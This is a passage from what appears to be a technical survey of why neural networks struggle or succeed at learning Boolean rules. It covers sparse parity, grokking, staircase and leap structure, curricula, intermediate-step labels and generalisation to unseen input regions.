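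Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, made this difference precise for sparse parity. They define effective width as the number of independent functions needed to approximate the outputs of all the hidden units. A thousand identical units have an effective width of 1. Once a learner knows which k inputs matter, a width proportional to k is enough to compute their parity. To find them among D inputs from gradients with error τ, the effective width has to be about

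Dᵏ⁻¹ × τ²,

leaving out logarithms and constants that depend on k. If N new examples reduce τ² to about 1/N, then effective width times examples has to be about Dᵏ⁻¹. For 50 inputs, that is 2,500 when three are relevant and about 312 million when six are.

This estimate applies to a version of the width that ignores the signs of the weights. For ordinary effective width, the proved lower bound is smaller by a factor of D, and Singh and colleagues only conjecture that the larger figure describes typical training. They tested the prediction on problems with three relevant inputs out of 5, 7, 9 or 11. Effective width summed over all training steps grew roughly as D², as predicted. But the largest problem has only 165 candidates, so the experiments provide little evidence about large ones.

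Gradient descent needs relatively few examples to learn XOR of two hidden inputs. Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, proved that ordinary SGD can learn it using a single hidden layer of ReLU units, with both layers trained together. Their inputs are d numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the label depends on whether the first two have the same sign. SGD needs about d examples, times a power of log d, which agrees with the nᵏ⁻¹ estimate for k = 2.

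In their proof, each hidden unit starts with a tiny component along one of four diagonal directions in the plane of the two relevant inputs. Early in training, each step multiplies this component by a roughly constant factor above 1, so small differences grow exponentially. The units then separate into four groups of similar total strength, one for each quadrant. Margalit Glasgow had proved in 2024 that SGD learns XOR from true/false inputs.

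Real-valued inputs are harder because some lie arbitrarily close to the boundary where the answer changes. The bound on the average loss shrinks extremely slowly, as 1/√(log log d). But Braun and Imaizumi prove that, with very high probability, the network correctly classifies inputs a fixed distance from the boundary, and in their simulations it misclassified only inputs very near the boundary.

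### Flat regions without bad local minima

A rule can be hard to learn even when training has no local minima, settings of the weights where every small change makes the error worse. Furman and colleagues show this for tree tensor networks, which combine inputs in a tree of small maps, each linear in each of its inputs separately. These networks are not MLPs, but they can represent any logical formula that uses each input once, including parity, and the statistical query bound applies to them.

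They proved that if such a network can represent the target, every local minimum whose weights are the smallest that compute its function is a global minimum. If training starts with minimal weights and takes infinitely small steps, the weights stay minimal. Even from other weights, there is always a path to a lower error along which the error never rises. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof of the main result on local minima.

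The difficulty comes from saddle points, where the slope is zero but some direction eventually leads down. For the parity of n inputs, Furman and colleagues found a saddle point near which the error falls by at most a constant times

distance^(n/2 + 1).

With 64 inputs, moving a distance of 0.1 can reduce the error by at most a constant times 10⁻³³. A path to lower error exists, but it has practically no slope for gradient descent to follow. The researchers suggest that similar flat regions make other hard targets slow to learn, though they have shown this only for parity.

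Their result means that removing bad local minima, which some MLPs are known to have, would not be enough to make premise 3 true for every rule a network can represent.

### Memorising first and finding the rule later

When a network trains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples, it can fit all of them long before it learns the rule. Its training accuracy reaches 100% while its test accuracy stays near 50% before rising suddenly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". When the network instead gets new examples at every step, it has nothing to memorise, so both accuracies stay low during the plateau.

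Barak and colleagues saw grokking on sparse parity when they used small training sets and weight decay. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons (2026)* gives the usual account of the first stage, when the network memorizes the training examples. In any small sample, the irrelevant inputs correlate with the labels by chance, and the network can combine many of these correlations to fit every example, but they don't hold for new inputs.

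For the second stage, *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) cites William Merrill and colleagues, who in 2023 described a competition between a dense part of the network, whose many active units memorise the examples, and a sparse part, whose few units compute the parity. Weight decay favours the sparse part because that part can produce the same answers with smaller weights overall.

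The size of the weights seems to matter. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) trained MLPs on sparse parity and measured the overall size of their weights when grokking happened. With weight decay fixed, varying the learning rate fourfold changed the time to grokking about fourfold, but changed the size of the weights at grokking by only about 3%. Changing the weight decay or the amount of training data did shift that size.

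The delay also occurs because training moves much faster in some directions than in others. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) illustrates this with a classifier with two input features, one of which varies far less than the other. Gradient descent quickly finds a line that separates the training points, but correcting the slow direction takes time proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the variance of the weaker feature. Starting with small weights shortens the delay.

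Their remedy rescales the gradient of a layer so that all its main directions have equal strength. They tried it on the parity of two inputs out of 400, three out of 100 and four out of 50. In each case, ordinary SGD stalled on the test data for a long time, whereas the rescaled version typically generalised within a few passes through the training data. The method still uses only gradients, so the statistical query bound still applies. It shortens the delay between memorising the training data and generalising, on problems that ordinary training also solves eventually.

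Grokking on parity is also far from universal. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports 15 runs on the parity of three inputs out of 20, 30 or 40, with strong weight decay, in which training and test accuracy rose together. It argues that test accuracy lags only if the network can reach a memorising solution with much larger weights than the rule. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) also found no delay with three relevant inputs out of 20. When trained on all the examples at once, the network needed about 300 to reach perfect test accuracy, although 17 would usually be enough to identify the rule.

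The delay tends to appear when data are scarce for the size of the network. In Edelman and colleagues' runs, it occurred when the training set was barely large enough for the network to succeed, so training on a smaller dataset took more steps. Singh and colleagues found a related effect when three of 10 inputs were relevant. As effective width increased, the networks fitted their training examples faster, but beyond a certain width they took longer to do well on test examples. One possible reason is that the output layer fits the training examples so quickly that little error remains to train the hidden units. Runs with stronger weight decay had a shorter delay.

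## Structure in rules and data that makes learning cheaper

The lower bounds for parity depend on how many candidate rules are uncorrelated with one another, so they do not carry over to every rule with the same number of relevant inputs. The number of uncorrelated rules grows as d⁴ for a product of four inputs out of d, but only as d for the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, because two such sums that start with the same input are correlated.

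Networks can represent the rules that are hard to learn as well as the easy ones. Furman and colleagues therefore argue that an explanation of why training succeeds cannot apply to all rules and must identify a property that practical rules have and parity lacks. Researchers have looked for this property in both the rules and the data.

### A staircase and a single product

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of three unknown inputs among d:

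x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The first function is the parity of three inputs. The second is a staircase, in which each term contains all the inputs in the previous term and one more. Its values are ±1 and ±3, so it is not strictly a logical function, but some logical functions have the same structure.

Suppose a hidden unit has weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ on the relevant inputs. Gradient descent changes w₁ in proportion to the average of label × x₁ × the slope of the unit's activation function. If that function is smooth and the weights are small, the average of the slope times a product of inputs is roughly proportional to the product of those inputs' weights. For parity, label × x₁ equals x₂x₃, so the signal for w₁ is proportional to w₂w₃. For the staircase, label × x₁ equals 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, and the 1 provides a signal however small the weights are.

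| Weight | Main signal from x₁x₂x₃ | Main signal from the staircase |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | w₂w₃ | constant |
| w₂ | w₁w₃ | w₁ |
| w₃ | w₁w₂ | w₁w₂ |

With 10,000 inputs, random starting weights are typically about 0.01. With parity, all three signals therefore start at about 0.0001, and detecting an average that small takes about 100 million examples. With the staircase, w₁ starts growing at once. As it approaches 1, the signal for w₂ rises from 0.01 to nearly 1, and once w₂ has grown too, the signal for w₃ becomes strong. The last row of the table is the same for both functions, but only the staircase has lower terms that make w₁ and w₂ grow first.

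Abbe and his co-authors proved that a wide network with one hidden layer can learn the staircase, but not the parity, from a number of examples proportional to d. Methods that only adjust the weights on a fixed list of features need on the order of d³ examples to learn either one. *The staircase property*, an earlier paper by Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), proved that deep networks can learn staircases in polynomial time with an unusual training method that adjusts one weight at a time. In the paper's experiments, more standard networks learned staircases with SGD.

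### Merged staircases and leaps

A function has the merged-staircase property if its Fourier terms can be put in an order where each adds at most one new input. A term doesn't have to contain the one before it. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ qualifies, because the last term contains only inputs that have already appeared. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not qualify, because x₃x₄ adds two new inputs at once.

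Abbe and colleagues proved that, in their setting, this property is necessary for learning from a number of examples proportional to d. It is also sufficient except for certain symmetric functions, whose coefficients make up a negligible share of all possible coefficients. However, there are only finitely many true/false functions of a given number of inputs, so their coefficients also make up a negligible share, and the theorem does not guarantee that any particular one can be learned from that many examples.

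The leap extends this idea to rules that introduce several inputs at once. The leap is the smallest k for which the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most k new inputs. The majority of three inputs has leap 1, since its single-input terms can come first and x₁x₂x₃ then adds no new inputs. The function that is true when three inputs are not all equal has only two-input terms apart from a constant, so its leap is 2. The parity of k inputs has leap k.

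Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjecture that SGD with a new example at each step learns a leap-k function in about

dᵏ⁻¹ steps, or d steps if k = 1.

Each step takes computation proportional to d for every hidden unit, so the total computation is about dᵏ, or d² if k = 1. These estimates omit logarithmic factors and constants, and apply when the number of relevant inputs stays fixed as d grows. With six relevant inputs out of 100, the total depends heavily on k.

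| Function | Leap | SGD steps | Examples for fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10⁴ | 10¹² |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | 100 | 10¹² |

In one experiment, a network with 300 hidden units learned a function of 14 inputs out of d = 100. The function's terms were x₁ and the products of the first five, nine and 14 inputs, so its leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The error fell in four drops separated by plateaus, and the last plateau took on the order of d⁴ steps, or 100 million. By the same formula, learning the product of 14 inputs alone would take about 10²⁶ steps.

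The proof covers much less than the conjecture. It applies to certain functions of normally distributed inputs, with smooth activation functions, layers trained one after the other and limits on weight size. For true/false inputs, the paper proves only a lower bound of order d to the power of the leap, for learners that use noisy averages of the label multiplied by a function of the inputs.

The idea still helps explain the order in which networks learn. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) applies it to a target made of two ReLU units. With bell-curve inputs, the leap also counts powers, so a term that depends on the square of one input has leap 2. Training first finds the direction midway between the two units, which gives a linear signal with leap 1. The direction that separates them gives only a weaker, quadratic signal.

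A rule with a low leap can still be hard to learn. A random truth table on eight inputs almost always has leap 1, because nearly all of its coefficients are nonzero. But they are typically about 1/16 in size, so a single input matches the answer on only about 53% of rows, or 47% if the coefficient is negative. Ordinary MLPs did poorly on such rules in Ghoukasian and Kratsios's tests. Also, the leap measures the difficulty of finding the relevant inputs, not of fitting the function once they are known. Abbe and colleagues give the example of a function that has leap 1 because its single-input terms identify every relevant input. It also contains a parity of many of those inputs, which may still be hard to fit.

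### Hierarchical staircases and depth

Building a product of 1,024 inputs takes 1,024 stages if each stage multiplies an earlier term by one new input, but only ten if each stage multiplies pairs of earlier terms. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) uses the faster construction to define hierarchical staircase functions. Each higher term in these functions is a product of at most D terms from earlier stages, where D is a fixed number such as 2 and single inputs are available from the start.

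With eight inputs, an example has these terms:

- x₁x₂, x₃x₄, x₅x₆ and x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄ and x₅x₆x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

Each line has the same total squared weight. A network can find the four pairs in its first layer, multiply them to get candidates for the next line, and so on. Ren and colleagues proved that a network whose depth grows logarithmically with the number of inputs can learn such functions with polynomially many examples, units and computing steps.

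Their network and training method are both specially designed. Each layer takes the original inputs and the terms found so far, and multiplies together every combination of up to D of them. Training then fits the coefficient of one product at a time, sets small coefficients to zero and passes the remaining products to the next layer. If two combinations give the same product, fitting the first accounts for that product's share of the label, so nothing is left for the second to fit. Training uses a new set of examples for each layer. The researchers leave ordinary training of all layers together as an open problem, though they show how to convert the finished network into a more standard one.

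A polynomial number of examples can also be very large. For 1,024 inputs and D = 2, there are about 2.1 million products to consider at each layer. The theorem then requires more than 10³⁵ examples per layer, ignoring constants. The method may need far fewer in practice, but the theorem does not show this.

Ren and colleagues also proved that networks with a constant number of layers cannot even approximate the functions in this example when the number of inputs d is large enough. The root-mean-square error is at least ¼ for a target whose average square is 1. They prove this by showing that each such network is close to a polynomial of degree much less than √d, and that at least a third of the target's weight is on products of √d or more inputs.

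This lower bound applies only to networks with smooth activation functions, such as tanh or the sigmoid but not ReLU, and with a limit on how much each layer's weights can lengthen a vector. With two hidden layers and d inputs, the limit is below d^(1/4096), so a factor of 2 is allowed only with more than 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ inputs. Without these conditions, depth isn't needed for representation. One hidden layer of |S| + 1 ReLU units can compute the parity of a set S, so 11,263 units are enough to compute the whole 1,024-input version of the example.

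### Inputs that reveal the relevant bits

Parity is hard to learn partly because the inputs are uniformly random. In *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) trained a network with 128 hidden ReLU units on the parity of five inputs out of 128. Training failed completely when each input was +1 with probability 0.5, but the network learned the rule perfectly when they raised the probability to 0.6.

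With this bias, each input averages 0.2 instead of 0. A guess that includes four of the five relevant inputs now matches the label 60% of the time instead of 50%, and a guess that includes three of them does so 52% of the time. A single relevant input still gives a weak signal, since its average product with the label is 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, compared with 0.00006 for an irrelevant input.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz extended this idea to tree-shaped Boolean circuits with two-input gates. Their local correlation assumption requires the output of every gate that affects the answer to correlate with the label by a minimum amount. Their model uses a small ReLU network to learn each gate, and this network sees only four input patterns. If the gate's output is positively correlated with the label, training raises the small network's output on patterns where the gate gives +1 and lowers it on the others.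 The small network thus learns the gate, and the next layer can use its output.

They proved that this works in polynomial time for the parity of log n inputs under most biased distributions. For each tree of AND and OR gates and their negations, they also constructed a distribution on which training recovers the circuit exactly. However, they trained the network one layer at a time and gave it the same wiring as the circuit, which already reveals much of the rule.

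Real data often contain many noisy measurements of the same few facts. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) models this with a small number of hidden bits, each with a cluster of noisy copies among the inputs. The label depends only on the hidden bits. For example, the label may be the parity of three hidden bits, and each copy may have a 20% chance of being wrong.

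Adding inputs to this model adds more copies of the hidden bits rather than irrelevant inputs. If a network starts with random weights of about 1/√d, a single input has little effect when d is large. But the weights on a cluster of d/3 copies combine to an effective weight of about 0.35 on the hidden bit, whatever the value of d. The product of two such weights, which provides the signal for a three-bit parity, therefore doesn't shrink as d grows.

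Cornacchia and Massoulié proved that the number of examples needed grows only as a power of log d if the number of hidden bits is fixed and every cluster carries enough signal. The theorem assumes a polynomial activation function and a training procedure that takes a single gradient step on the hidden layer, then trains the output layer. In experiments with ordinary SGD and 1,000 hidden ReLU units, the number of examples needed to learn a three-bit parity stayed essentially constant once d was large enough, but increased as the copies became noisier.

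They also trained networks to identify three cell types from gene activity, using data from about 12,000 cells. The learning curves were nearly identical for all networks with 200 or more genes as inputs. This supports the claim that redundant inputs make learning only slightly harder, but the three types form well-separated groups, so the task is much easier than learning a parity.

### Easier examples first

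Training on biased examples can reveal which inputs matter without teaching the network to compute parity on uniform examples. If each of 100 inputs is true with probability 5%, nearly all the examples have only a few true inputs, while uniform examples have about 50. A network can therefore fit the biased examples and still be wrong on uniform ones.

In *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) train a network in stages. The network first learns which inputs are relevant from strongly biased examples, then learns the parity of those inputs from uniform ones. This progression from easier to harder examples is called a curriculum. The drawback is that someone must correctly label inputs drawn from whatever distribution the method requires.

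Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) removed this requirement in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*. Their examples come from one mixture of biased and uniform inputs, and the curriculum only changes the order. They proved that, in some settings, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can learn large parities if the biased examples come first. Fully connected networks that get the same mixture in random order cannot learn them in the same number of steps, even if they are wider or deeper. The trainer can sort a clearly divided mixture without knowing the rule, by counting the true inputs in each example.

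### Labels for intermediate steps

A parity of 64 inputs can be broken into 63 XORs of two values each. Thirty-two of them combine pairs of inputs, 16 combine those results, and so on. If there are 128 inputs and the training examples include only the final answer, there are about 2.4 × 10³⁷ possible sets of 64 inputs. If the examples also include the result of every XOR, each XOR can be learned separately. The last one has the most possible pairs, 17,955, because its two values could be any of the 128 inputs or 62 earlier results.

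Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that gradient descent can use such labels to learn the parity of half the inputs in polynomial time. Their model is a wide recurrent ReLU network that outputs the intermediate results one by one before the answer. During training, it receives the correct earlier results, and afterwards it uses its own. The chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. For 63 steps with an error rate of 0.1% each, this upper limit is 6.3%.

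The result extends to every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, provided the training data contain enough intermediate results. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn some of these functions from inputs and final answers alone. The extended result is good evidence that gradient descent can learn complicated logic, but it gives little support to the argument from size, because whoever writes the intermediate labels for a parity must already know which inputs matter and how to combine them.

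A learner may not always need complete solutions in its training examples. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaBack, which shows a language model the beginning of a correct solution and rewards it for completing the rest. The next time an example is used, AdaBack reveals less of its solution if the model did well on it and more if it did badly.

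One test of AdaBack uses a chain of 16 parities. At each step, the model chooses a bit freely, then must give the parity of that bit, the next input bit and the previous parity. A model that guesses every parity gets the whole chain right once in 65,536 attempts on average, so it almost never earns the full reward. When AdaBack reveals all but the last step, a guess succeeds half the time. The model can learn that step, then the last two, and so on.

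A Llama model with about a billion weights learned the task from 1,024 training examples in fewer than 700 iterations. Training on complete solutions followed by ordinary reinforcement learning taught it only the output format. An earlier method that revealed parts of solutions without adapting to the model's progress reached a reward of 0.8 out of 1 after more than 16,000 iterations.

AdaBack also improved results on school and competition mathematics for models without earlier instruction training. It didn't help models that had already had such training or had seen most types of problem before. It requires complete solutions, even though it shows the model only part of each. These models are Transformers that write out their reasoning, so the results don't show that an MLP could do the same in one pass.

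### Whether useful rules have this structure

Tomaso Poggio argues that all the functions computers can evaluate in practice share a helpful structure called compositional sparsity. A compositionally sparse function is composed of a manageable number of simpler functions, each with only a few inputs. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo, Poggio and colleagues (2025) prove in *Position* that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. The proof converts the computer's steps into a Boolean circuit of polynomial size, which a network of similar size can reproduce.

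In *A Perspective*, Poggio (2026) goes further, proposing compositional sparsity as a single explanation for why networks can represent such functions, find them in training and generalise. He argues that training by gradient descent avoids exponential computation because the number of weights is not exponential.

Parity is a counterexample to that step, because it is a composition of two-input XORs, yet standard gradient descent makes almost no progress on large parities. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge that compositional sparsity is "not sufficient for efficient learnability". They cite a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich and others that no efficient algorithm of any kind can learn all polynomial-size circuits from examples if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on the assumption that they exist.

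Poggio argues that a network can learn the whole function if the data expose every component function, because each component is simple and easy to learn. The theorem of Wies and colleagues has the same requirement. Some text contains worked steps, but many records do not. For instance, a benefits office may keep each applicant's details and the final decision, but not the result of each check.

Many written rules are also easier than parity because they use only AND and OR, so making an input true can never change the answer from true to false. With uniform inputs, the Fourier coefficient of each single input then equals the share of rows on which changing that input changes the answer. This share is above zero for every relevant input, so these rules have leap 1. For "resident AND (unemployed OR disabled)", residence alone matches the answer on 87.5% of rows, and each of the other conditions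 matches it on 62.5%.

The signal from each input can still be very weak. In an AND of 20 inputs, changing a given input changes the output on only two of more than a million rows, although a network that always outputs "false" is right on all but one row. Rules that allow either of two conditions but not both are XORs, and the parity checks that computers use to detect errors in stored data are parity functions.

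There is some direct evidence of useful correlations for less explicit rules, such as those that relate photographs to their categories. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained a network to classify ImageNet photographs from a single 3 × 3-pixel patch. The right category was among its five best guesses 2.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. So even a tiny part of a photograph carries some information about the label, unlike an incomplete set of a parity's inputs.

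## Unfamiliar inputs and chains of inference

In most of the tests so far, the inputs came from the same source as the training examples. Premise 4, that learning holds on inputs absent from the training data, covers two situations. The training data may omit some rows of the truth table by chance, or it may omit a whole region, such as every row where a particular input is true.

### Missing rows and missing regions

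Suppose a benefits office uses the rule "resident AND (unemployed OR disabled)" but only has records of residents, because the front desk turned everyone else away. The shorter rule "unemployed OR disabled" then fits every record. A network that learned the shorter rule would score 100% on held-out records from the same office, but it would approve unemployed non-residents once an online form let them apply.

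The bounds on the number of examples assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the examples, so they don't apply here. Collecting more records from the same office doesn't help either.

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) isolate this problem by training a network on every row outside a chosen region and measuring its average error inside that region. This rules out both a shortage of examples as the cause of failure and memorising as the cause of success. If one of 15 binary inputs is held fixed during training, the network sees 16,384 rows and misses the other 16,384. There are 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ Boolean functions that fit the rows it has seen, so its error on the unseen rows depends on which of these functions training favours.

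### The identity function

The identity function returns its input unchanged. In *Multilayer Perceptrons*, Marcus states that every MLP can represent this function but that in some cases an MLP cannot learn it. In the standard case, the network has one input unit and one output unit for each digit of a binary number and is trained only on even numbers.

| Input | Identity | Typical output after training on even numbers |
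|---|---|---|
| 0110 (6) | 0110 | 0110 |
| 1110 (14) | 1110 | 1110 |
| 0111 (7) | 0111 | 0110 |
| 1111 (15) | 1111 | 1110 |

This happens because training leaves a weight unchanged when its input is 0. Even binary numbers end in 0, so the weights from the last input keep their random starting values. The target for the last output is also always 0, so training pushes that output towards 0 whatever the other digits are. The other three output units learn to copy their digits, but this does not help the fourth learn to do the same, because it has its own weights and error.

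The network's answers are consistent with its training data, because "round down to the nearest even number" fits all the examples as well as identity does. Abbe and colleagues argue more generally that no one can expect an algorithm to do well outside its training region unless there is some reason it would. Marcus's case matters because people shown the same examples would usually guess identity, and a plain MLP has no comparable bias toward it.

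### Shared weights, other encodings and wider data

One solution is to use the same weights for every digit. If a single small unit handles each position in turn, it learns to copy from the first three digits and then copies the fourth as well. This works, but the designer has built in the assumption that all positions follow the same rule. The same design would be wrong for a task where the last digit should become 0.

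A different encoding can also help. If one input unit holds the whole number, a linear unit with weight 1 and constant 0 reproduces 6 and 8, and it also reproduces 7. Marcus notes that the encoding determines which inputs a network treats as similar. "Cat" resembles "cab" and "chat" if the units stand for sounds, and "dog" and "lion" if they stand for meanings. But a designer can choose input units that already contain the function the network is supposed to learn, an objection Marcus credits to Minsky and Papert.

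Coding the digits as −1 and +1 removes the zero from the training rule but does not solve the problem. The last input is now always −1 during training, so its weight changes along with the output unit's constant. If both start at zero, a single linear output unit reaches its target of −1 with a weight of ½ and a constant of −½. When the last digit becomes +1, the output is ½ − ½ = 0, halfway between the two answers.

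The most direct remedy is to train on more varied examples, and few extra ones may be needed. Suppose the training set contains all eight even four-digit binary numbers and one odd number, with digits coded as −1 and +1. The only weighted sum of individual inputs that gives the correct last output for all nine examples ignores the first three digits and copies the fourth. More complicated functions also fit these examples, so the network still needs a bias toward simple ones, and whoever chooses the data must know which kind of example is missing.

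### When an input never changes

The same difficulty arises with XOR, which equals the product x₁x₂ when true is coded as −1 and false as +1. If x₂ is always +1 in training, x₁x₂ equals x₁, so a network that copies x₁ fits every example. That network is wrong on every input where x₂ = −1, because the correct output is then −x₁.

Abbe and colleagues use the Fourier expansion to predict which fit to the data a network will learn. Their lowest-degree fit puts as little squared weight as possible on the largest parities, then as little as possible on those one size smaller, and so on. Only one such fit exists, because if two different fits had the same squared weight at each size, their average would also match the data and would have less squared weight at some size. The rules below show how this fit behaves.

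| Target | Rows missing from training | Lowest-degree fit | Answers on the missing rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | x₂ is true | x₁ | all wrong |
| x₁x₂ | both inputs are true | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | wrong |
| Majority of three | x₁ and x₂ are both true | ½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) | wrong if x₃ is false |
| x₁x₂x₃ | two or more inputs are true | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 | wrong if exactly two are true |

In the second row, the fit gives −3 when both inputs are true. If any negative number counts as true, this function is OR. So a network trained without examples of someone taking both the cake and the ice cream learns that taking both is allowed.

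The benefits office is another example of this pattern. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the lowest-degree fit never depends on an input that stayed fixed during training. This is because replacing that input with its constant value lowers a function's degree profile, the list of squared weights at each size, without changing its fit to the data. A learner that always picks the lowest-degree fit therefore fails on every rule in which that input matters.

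### Networks proved to choose the lowest-degree fit

Abbe and colleagues have proofs for three kinds of network, none of which is an ordinary MLP with all its layers trained.

Their main theorem covers the random features model, a network with one hidden layer of fixed random weights, in which training adjusts only the output weights. With d inputs, a hidden unit's correlation with a product of k particular inputs is typically about 1/√(dᵏ), so producing that product with a coefficient of 1 takes output weights whose squares add up to about dᵏ. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the fit with the smallest sum of squares. With 100 inputs, the sum is about 100 for x₁ and 10,000 for x₁x₂, so the mixture with the smallest sum is about 99% x₁ and 1% x₁x₂, ignoring constants.

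The theorem applies when the rule depends on a fixed number of inputs, the total number of inputs grows and the hidden layer is extremely wide. The activation function must also generate products of every size up to the number of relevant inputs. The preference is weaker with ReLU, because it does not always favor a product of three inputs over a product of four. With an activation function that squares its input, single inputs have no advantage over pairs.

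The other two proofs concern linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear function. One covers networks that give each input its own chain of weights, and the other covers fully connected two-layer networks, under a condition on the starting weights. These networks can compute only weighted sums of single inputs, so the proofs can show only that a network replaces a fixed input with a constant.

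These proofs do show an effect of depth. In the −1/+1 version of the identity example, the last input and the constant contributed equally to a single layer's output. Suppose the last input instead passes through two weights in sequence, both starting at 0.01. The constant changes at full speed, while each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so both barely move. By the time the output reaches −1, the last input contributes less than 0.1% of it. Changing that input to +1 then leaves the output very close to −1, a confident wrong answer where the single layer gave an undecided one.

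### Measurements on MLPs and Transformers

The evidence for MLPs is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained an MLP with four hidden layers on three functions of 15 inputs, including XOR without the training examples in which both of its inputs were true. The network learned a mixture of the lowest-degree fit and the higher-degree target, which they call a "leaky" version of the lowest-degree fit. Large learning rates could increase the target's share of the mixture.

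A leak does not necessarily correct any answers. When x₂ is always +1 in the training data, a mixture that gives the true rule a share a is (1 − a)x₁ + a·x₁x₂. On the missing rows, where x₂ is −1, this equals (1 − 2a)x₁, which has the right sign only if a is above ½. For XOR trained without the rows where both inputs are true, the share has to exceed ¾.

Transformers that could combine information from all positions closely followed the lowest-degree fit, even when the target stayed the same as its 15 inputs were shifted around a circle and the lowest-degree fit did not. So in this test, low degree mattered more than symmetry.

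Two changes weakened the preference for lower-degree fits. When the target was a parity of four inputs, one of them fixed, and there were no irrelevant inputs, a Transformer almost recovered the true rule. Adding a few irrelevant inputs brought back the lower-degree fit. The second change restricted each position to using itself and earlier positions, and removed the labels marking each input's position. For the XOR of the first two of 16 inputs, the true rule's share then averaged 0.55 when the first input was fixed and about zero when the second was. The two cases are logically the same, so how such a network extrapolates can depend on the order in which the inputs are listed.

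### Longer inputs

Researchers often test whether a network trained on short problems can solve longer ones. Abbe and colleagues study a version of this test in which the number of inputs is fixed and training includes only rows with at most r true inputs. They prove that exactly one function of degree r or less fits all these rows. When the target is a parity of k inputs, with k larger than r, the fitted function's average squared error exceeds the square of the binomial coefficient C(k − 1, r). With k = 15 and r = 6, the error exceeds nine million, although the correct outputs are only −1 and +1.

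An MLP trained on the parity of 15 inputs showed the same tendency in a milder form. The researchers trained on rows with at most a set number of true inputs, varying this limit from six to ten, and also on the full table. A limit of ten still includes 94% of all rows, and a limit of six includes 30%. As the limit fell, the weight on the full parity shrank and the weight on smaller parities grew.

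Sharing weights across positions doesn't solve this problem. Rearranging the inputs leaves parity unchanged, but it never turns a row with six true inputs into one with seven. Majority has a more useful symmetry, since flipping every input flips the answer. With 15 inputs, the rows with at most seven true inputs therefore determine all the others, provided that the network is designed to have this symmetry.

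Taken literally, the lowest-degree prediction is too pessimistic about rows missing at random. If a network learned the parity of 15 inputs from every row except the all-true one, the lowest-degree fit would give 32,767 for that row instead of −1. But Paren's MLPs learned the parity of 11 out of 22 inputs from 80,000 random rows and predicted the remaining rows correctly. They learned this degree-11 term even though there are 110,056 parities of six or fewer of those inputs, and a weighted sum of that many can normally fit 80,000 labels. The theorem of Abbe and colleagues concerns missing regions defined by a few relevant inputs, not rows missing at random.

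They also used this preference to design a curriculum, which first trains on rows with few true inputs and raises the limit step by step, so that each low-degree fit identifies more of the relevant inputs. An MLP trained this way learned the parity of 30 inputs, while the same network without the curriculum failed even with 100,000 examples.

### From evaluating a function to drawing inferences

A Boolean function maps a set of inputs to one output, but inference can take many rounds because each conclusion can lead to others. Given "A" and "if A then B", a reasoner concludes B and adds it to the known facts. If C is also known, it can then apply "if B and C then D" to conclude D. The process stops when no rule produces anything new.

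For a fixed number of statements, the result of this process is still a Boolean function, so some MLP computes it exactly. With 20 statements, for example, there are 380 possible rules of the form "if X then Y", so 400 true/false inputs can record which facts and rules are given. The output is whether a certain statement follows from them.

But that network cannot accept a problem with 21 statements, because it has no inputs for the extra facts and rules. A larger network can, but its weights for the new inputs are untrained. The same difficulty arises in the identity problem, with digits instead of whole statements.

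### Fixed depth and chains of growing length

If a network applies one rule of a chain in each round of inference, and each round takes its own layers, a chain of 1,024 rules needs 1,024 rounds. A network that combines rules needs only ten. From "if A then B" and "if B then C" it derives "if A then C", so the first round gives every chain of two rules, the second every chain of four, and the tenth every chain of 1,024. Each round needs one layer of ANDs and one of ORs, so depth grows with the logarithm of the chain's length.

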